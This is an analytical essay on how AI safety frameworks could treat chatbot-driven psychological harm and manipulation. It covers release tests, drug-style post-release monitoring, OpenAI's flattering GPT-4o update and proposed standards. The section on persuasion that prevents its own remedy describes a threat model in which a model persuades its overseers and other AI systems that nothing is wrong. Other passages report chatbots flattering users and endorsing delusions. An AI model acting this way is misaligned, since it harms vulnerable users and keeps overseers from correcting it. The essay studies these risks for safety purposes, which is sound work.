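Delaying a model's release can make psychological harm worse. By OpenAI's own estimate, its October 2025 update to GPT-5 made bad replies in mental health conversations much rarer. If a strict threshold had blocked the update because its replies still weren't good enough, people would have kept using the worse version. Any sensible rule therefore has to compare a new model with the one it would replace.

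Crossing a threshold doesn't have to lead to a ban, however. OpenAI notes that safeguards take many forms and that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A company could release a model but limit its memory or its use by children until the company had better evidence. Badly chosen safeguards could also do harm, for instance if a chatbot refused to discuss suicide at all. The Partnership on AI warns that some legal requirements in this area may lack evidence.

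A capability threshold for manipulation raises more concerns about free expression than one for mental health harm. Persuasion is an ordinary part of politics, so someone has to decide when it becomes manipulation. A company could use that power to weaken arguments it dislikes, and a government could press it to do so. Rules against distressing content could also block a novel about suicide or an honest account of a massacre.

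A threshold can avoid some of this by targeting methods of persuasion instead of opinions. A company could test whether a model invents facts, hides its purpose or exploits someone's fear, whichever side it is arguing for. Users could still argue for any position. Graders would still disagree about what is deceptive, especially in politics, so the rule would be safest if it covered only flagrant cases and outsiders could check the results.

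### Persuasion that prevents its own remedy

Mowshowitz's main argument for a persuasion threshold has little to do with distress. He thinks OpenAI dropped the category because it sees persuasion as mundane and reversible, and that this may stop being true as models improve. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If people can fix a harm after it starts, a framework can reasonably leave it out.
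2. Somebody has to decide to fix it.
3. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince those people that nothing is wrong, or that the model isn't unusually persuasive. It might convince other AI systems too.
4. A harm could therefore be slow and fixable in theory, and still nobody would fix it.

Mowshowitz expects this problem to start well below OpenAI's old Critical level. That seems plausible, because a model might only have to convince the few executives or officials who could withdraw it, rather than almost everyone. An experiment that measures the average change in thousands of strangers' opinions could miss this danger.

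Public measures such as labels on synthetic images would do little against a model like that, which weakens OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz also put OpenAI's reasoning to the company's o3 model and got the reply that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", along with a recommendation for at least a research category. This is weak evidence, since chatbots tend to agree with the person asking.

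There are good reasons to doubt that persuasion will become this powerful. Experiments show models changing some people's minds, but persuading a safety team to disregard its own test results would be much harder. The people in charge can also consult colleagues who have never spoken to the model, or get counterarguments from a rival's model. But these defenses work best if a company sets them up before it needs them. Testing for a threshold that no model has reached takes relatively few resources, while waiting until a model is persuasive enough to interfere with the decision could do a great deal of harm.

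Karnofsky suggests a more measurable threshold, which a model would reach by dramatically increasing how much professional persuasion a given amount of money can buy. Suppose a campaign currently pays $200 for each vote it changes, and a model cuts this to $2 (both prices are invented). A $10 million budget would then change 5 million votes instead of 50,000. This measure covers cheap, competent persuasion at scale, which OpenAI's 2023 levels largely left out.

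The price of a real vote would be hard to measure. Some kinds of manipulation might also provoke an effective response. In Karnofsky's example, early losses from fraud could lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage became too great. Elections have no equivalent of a bank that can freeze a suspicious payment, so the case for a threshold is probably stronger for elections than for fraud.

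None of this supports a similar threshold for mental health. A chatbot that makes people depressed doesn't thereby convince its developer to keep it running. The developer can still retrain it, although users may defend it, since people tend to rate conversations highly even when they could distort their beliefs.

Karnofsky proposes no mental health threshold, and one would fit poorly with one of his criteria, which reserves thresholds for dangers that need difficult safeguards. He thinks developers should make easy fixes as soon as a risk looks plausible. OpenAI raised its share of acceptable replies in difficult mental health conversations from 27% to more than 90% in about two months, without waiting for a more capable model. If fixes like that are available, a company shouldn't wait for a threshold to make them. Changes that reduce how much time people spend with a chatbot may be harder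 to get, because they could cost the company money.

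## How could a framework count psychological harm in practice?

A framework could help chatbot users most by requiring a company to test how each new version treats people in distress, try it on a small share of users first, and keep monitoring it after release. The framework could base the amount of testing and monitoring on the number of users.

### Four designs

| Design | What triggers action | What the developer must do | What it would miss |
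|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for manipulation | In experiments, the model changes minds or behavior much more than skilled humans do | Hold the release until safeguards are good enough | Mental illness from ordinary use; older models that someone has trained to persuade |
| Release test of propensity | A new version treats simulated users in distress worse than the current version does, or fails flagrantly | Fix the new version and keep the current one running meanwhile | Anything the test leaves out; harm that takes months |
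| Reach trigger | The product passes a set number of users | Assess the risks, pay for outside audits and give researchers data | Small apps with very vulnerable users |
| Post-release trigger | Bad replies or serious cases become more common | Investigate, then restrict or withdraw the version | Harm that nobody reports or connects with the chatbot |

Testing a chatbot for psychological harm before release takes fairly little work. The audit of nine chatbots by Weilnhammer and colleagues used only 90 simulated conversations per chatbot, and a developer could run far more before every update. The audit also scored 13 kinds of risk separately, so a developer could set a limit for each instead of letting good results on one make up for bad results on another.

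The EU's Digital Services Act already bases some duties on a product's reach. Social networks and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits. For chatbots, hours of use might be a better measure than number of users. A companion app with a million users who each spend two hours a day on it takes up more total time than a chatbot that 20 million people use for five minutes a day.

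### How drug monitoring finds rare harms

When a regulator approves a drug, often only a few thousand people have taken it in trials. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of participants.) Among ten million patients, that would mean 10,000 reactions. Regulators therefore keep looking after approval:

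1. **They collect suspicions.** Doctors, patients and manufacturers report reactions that a drug might have caused. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, doesn't ask for proof.
2. **They look for unusual patterns.** One common method divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share for all other drugs. If psychosis appears in 2% of reports about one drug and 0.5% of reports about the others, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 2 or more, based on at least three cases, is a common reason to look closer.
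3. **They check whether the drug is responsible.** They ask whether the symptoms began after the patient started the drug and faded after the patient stopped. They may also compare the medical records of people who took it with those of similar people who didn't.
4. **They act.** They can add a warning, limit who may take the drug, order another study or withdraw it.

Reports can also mislead regulators, especially about psychiatric reactions. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration put its strongest warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal thoughts and hostility. A trial of more than 8,000 smokers published in 2016 found no significant increase in such problems, and the agency removed the warning that year. The warning had probably led some smokers to avoid a useful drug.

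### What could carry over to chatbots

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme to cover mental health harms from AI. Developers' incident reports under the EU's Code of Practice could supply some of the same information, but patients, families and doctors would need a way to report too.

Reports from families matter because someone with a delusion usually doesn't think anything is wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts of harm that people sent to an online survey, some about themselves and others about a relative, partner or friend. Many described delusions, intensive use and a chatbot that seemed to confirm the person's beliefs. Investigators can use these accounts to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how common such cases are, because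 people chose whether to respond.

Counting news stories has a similar problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of news reports for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found eight cases in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Such cases may have become more common, but chatbots also gained users and journalists began looking for these stories.

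A chatbot company could do better than this because its usage records are more complete than those available to drug regulators. A doctor often doesn't know whether a patient even took the pills. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that companies share anonymized data on harmful incidents with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, since these could reveal early warning signs.

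Two parts of the system for reporting drug side effects would work poorly for chatbots. A pill stays the same for years, but a company can change a chatbot several times in a few months, so every report would need to record the version. Chatbots also aren't prescribed, so there is no prescribing doctor who saw the user before the trouble started.

### OpenAI's review team

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began getting strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

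OpenAI has since started looking, but it can't have people read everything it finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 630,000 weekly users who may show signs of psychosis or mania would take about 2,600 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes is also only enough to read a small fraction of Allan Brooks's million words.

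After finding a dangerous conversation, a company still has to decide what to do about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report about a user who had described gun violence over several days. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI blocked the account but didn't contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Months later the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Altman apologized to the town in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

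That standard for calling the police would be a poor one for psychological harm. Someone who is slowly becoming psychotic may threaten nobody, and a police visit could make things worse. ChatGPT can instead alert parents when a teenager seems to be planning self-harm, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that this safeguard had failed.

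A review team also deals with users one at a time. Reviewers who block an account or send someone a hotline number may help that person without asking whether the latest version of the model is producing more such cases. To find out, someone would have to compare the cases, which is what makes drug monitoring useful.

Privacy will limit what reviewers can see. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small team of people. Many users would welcome the privacy, but human reviewers might never see a delusion that builds over weeks.

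### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran several sensible checks on this update and released it anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some users, who preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, an update to the chatbot, felt off because it was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Engineers found that they had trained it too heavily on exchanges that users had liked.

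OpenAI had no test for this kind of flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A test might not have changed the decision, since employees had already noticed the problem and nobody was obliged to act on their warning. A framework would have helped only if it had barred release after a bad result.

The quick withdrawal was also less successful than it looks. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and Altman soon acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after the withdrawal. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back on delusions. Complaints are a good way to identify chatbots that annoy people, but not ones that people like too much.

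OpenAI also had a reason to be slow. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### One update under all four designs

Suppose a company with 600 million weekly users makes its chatbot slightly more agreeable. The change is subtler than HH, so nobody makes fun of it. Each month it causes one extra serious breakdown for every 100,000 users, or 6,000 in total. (These numbers are invented.)

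| Design | Would it catch the update? | When? | Extra breakdowns by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for manipulation | No | Never | 6,000 a month, with no end |
| Release test of propensity | Probably, if the simulated users have delusions and the conversations are long | Before release | None |
| Reach trigger | Only if the extra duties include assessing each update | Before release, or at the next yearly audit | None, or up to 72,000 |
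| Monitoring of replies, starting with 1% of users | Probably | Within two weeks | About 30 |
| Monitoring of illness, after full release | Perhaps | After many months | 36,000 after six months |

The manipulation threshold fails because an agreeable chatbot mostly strengthens what people already believe. It might score lower than the old version in an experiment that measured how far it could move people toward a view they didn't hold.

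A company can detect a harmful update more easily by checking the model's responses than by counting users in crisis. In a trial on 1% of users, or six million people, about 4,200 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week even without the update. The update would cause only about 14 more breakdowns a week, too few to notice. But suppose the old version endorsed a delusion in 1% of those 4,200 users' conversations and the new one does so in 3%. If each user had one conversation, the company would find about 126 conversations with an endorsed delusion instead of 42, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

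After a full release, the update would add about 1,400 breakdowns a week. With 420,000 users already showing signs, that would be an increase of 0.3%, which a small adjustment to the detector could hide completely. The company would probably need medical records to find the harm, or a journalist might find it first.

A trial on a few users is therefore very valuable, but only if the company measures the right thing, which OpenAI didn't do with HH.

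### Why the safeguards differ from those for weapons

A chatbot can refuse a request for help with a biological weapon and end the conversation, but doing the same to a distressed user could cause harm. Ni and Yang (2025) call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They describe a person who felt completely understood by a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted a conversation about trauma and self-harm, leaving the person distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist suddenly dropping a patient, and fear that it could discourage people from seeking help again.

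They propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If one came, it would acknowledge the person's distress and say plainly which rule applied. It would then offer a few options, such as writing to a friend or planning a call to a helpline, and help with the one the person chose.

This approach sounds kinder, but it rests on counseling theory and a few user reports rather than a trial. It could also encourage the dependence it is supposed to avoid. One suggested closing line is "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working for you." A lonely user might take that as an invitation to keep confiding in the chatbot instead of a person.

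A company can also add protection without stopping the conversation. Stamatis and colleagues describe a separate safety system for the chatbot Ash, in which a fast model flags possible signs of suicide risk and a slower one checks them. If the slower model confirms the risk, the user sees crisis resources and the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

Securing a model's weights also protects much less against psychological harm than against weapons. It makes sense for a manipulation threshold, because it can stop a propagandist from stealing a persuasive model and removing its safeguards. But a lonely user talks to the developer's own copy, and securing the weights doesn't affect those conversations.

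Even withdrawing a harmful version can hurt people. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. Doctors usually reduce an antidepressant gradually because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. A company could similarly warn attached users before a planned change, though it shouldn't leave a dangerous version running for their sake.

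### Existing proposals

The proposal closest to a frontier safety framework is AI Safety Levels for Mental Health (ASL-MH). The psychiatrist Grant Brenner proposed it in *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*. He modeled it on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and called it preliminary.

| Level | What the system does | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General tasks, with no mental health function | Basic ethics guidelines |
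| 2 | Provides information about mental health | Expert review; no personalized advice |
| 3 | Offers emotional support and tracks moods | Human oversight; not for settings with severely ill patients |
| 4 | Helps clinicians assess patients and make decisions | Licensed professionals only |
| 5 | Gives personalized therapeutic guidance | Shared care, with mandatory human oversight |
| 6 | Advanced therapeutic reasoning, with unknown capabilities | Research only, with a moratorium on release |

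No major developer seems to have adopted ASL-MH, although *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites it as one of several proposed frameworks.

Brenner's proposal would need a lot of work before a company could use it. Anthropic's levels rise with the danger a model poses, while Brenner's mostly rise with the clinical job a product is meant to do. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, which suggests level 1, but many people use it for emotional support (level 3) or as a therapist (level 5). A company could choose level 1 and change nothing. If Brenner classified products by how people use them, ChatGPT would need human oversight for a very large number of conversations. The proposal also has no tests or numerical limits, so an update that made a chatbot more flattering wouldn't change its level.

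*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is more practical because it is an actual test. One chatbot plays users who may be suicidal, using characters developed with clinical guidance, and the test rates the model on its conversations with them. Belli, Bentley and colleagues have already run it on models from four leading providers. A developer could include it in release testing, though so far it covers only suicide risk.

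Most of the team works for Spring Health, a mental health company, which has pledged to set up independent governance for the test. Digital Health Insights reports that the test's backers hope industry support will help it last. Providers whose models appear in the results haven't necessarily agreed to delay a release over a bad score.

Whitmer objects to giving a chatbot a single score for failures of every severity, and proposes four categories of failure in a crisis and the kinds of evidence needed to support a safety claim about each. This approach would suit a release rule well, because a thousand slightly clumsy replies shouldn't count the same as one that helps someone plan a suicide.

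Other proposals would make companies prove more to outsiders. Jacob Ward's *Independent Validation of AI Mental-Health Safety Measures Act* outlines a proposed California law that would require developers to show that their mental health safeguards work. California has since required independent audits of companion chatbots that children use, but not of those that only adults use. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends that a trusted outside evaluator be used and that developers let researchers test the same models that users get.
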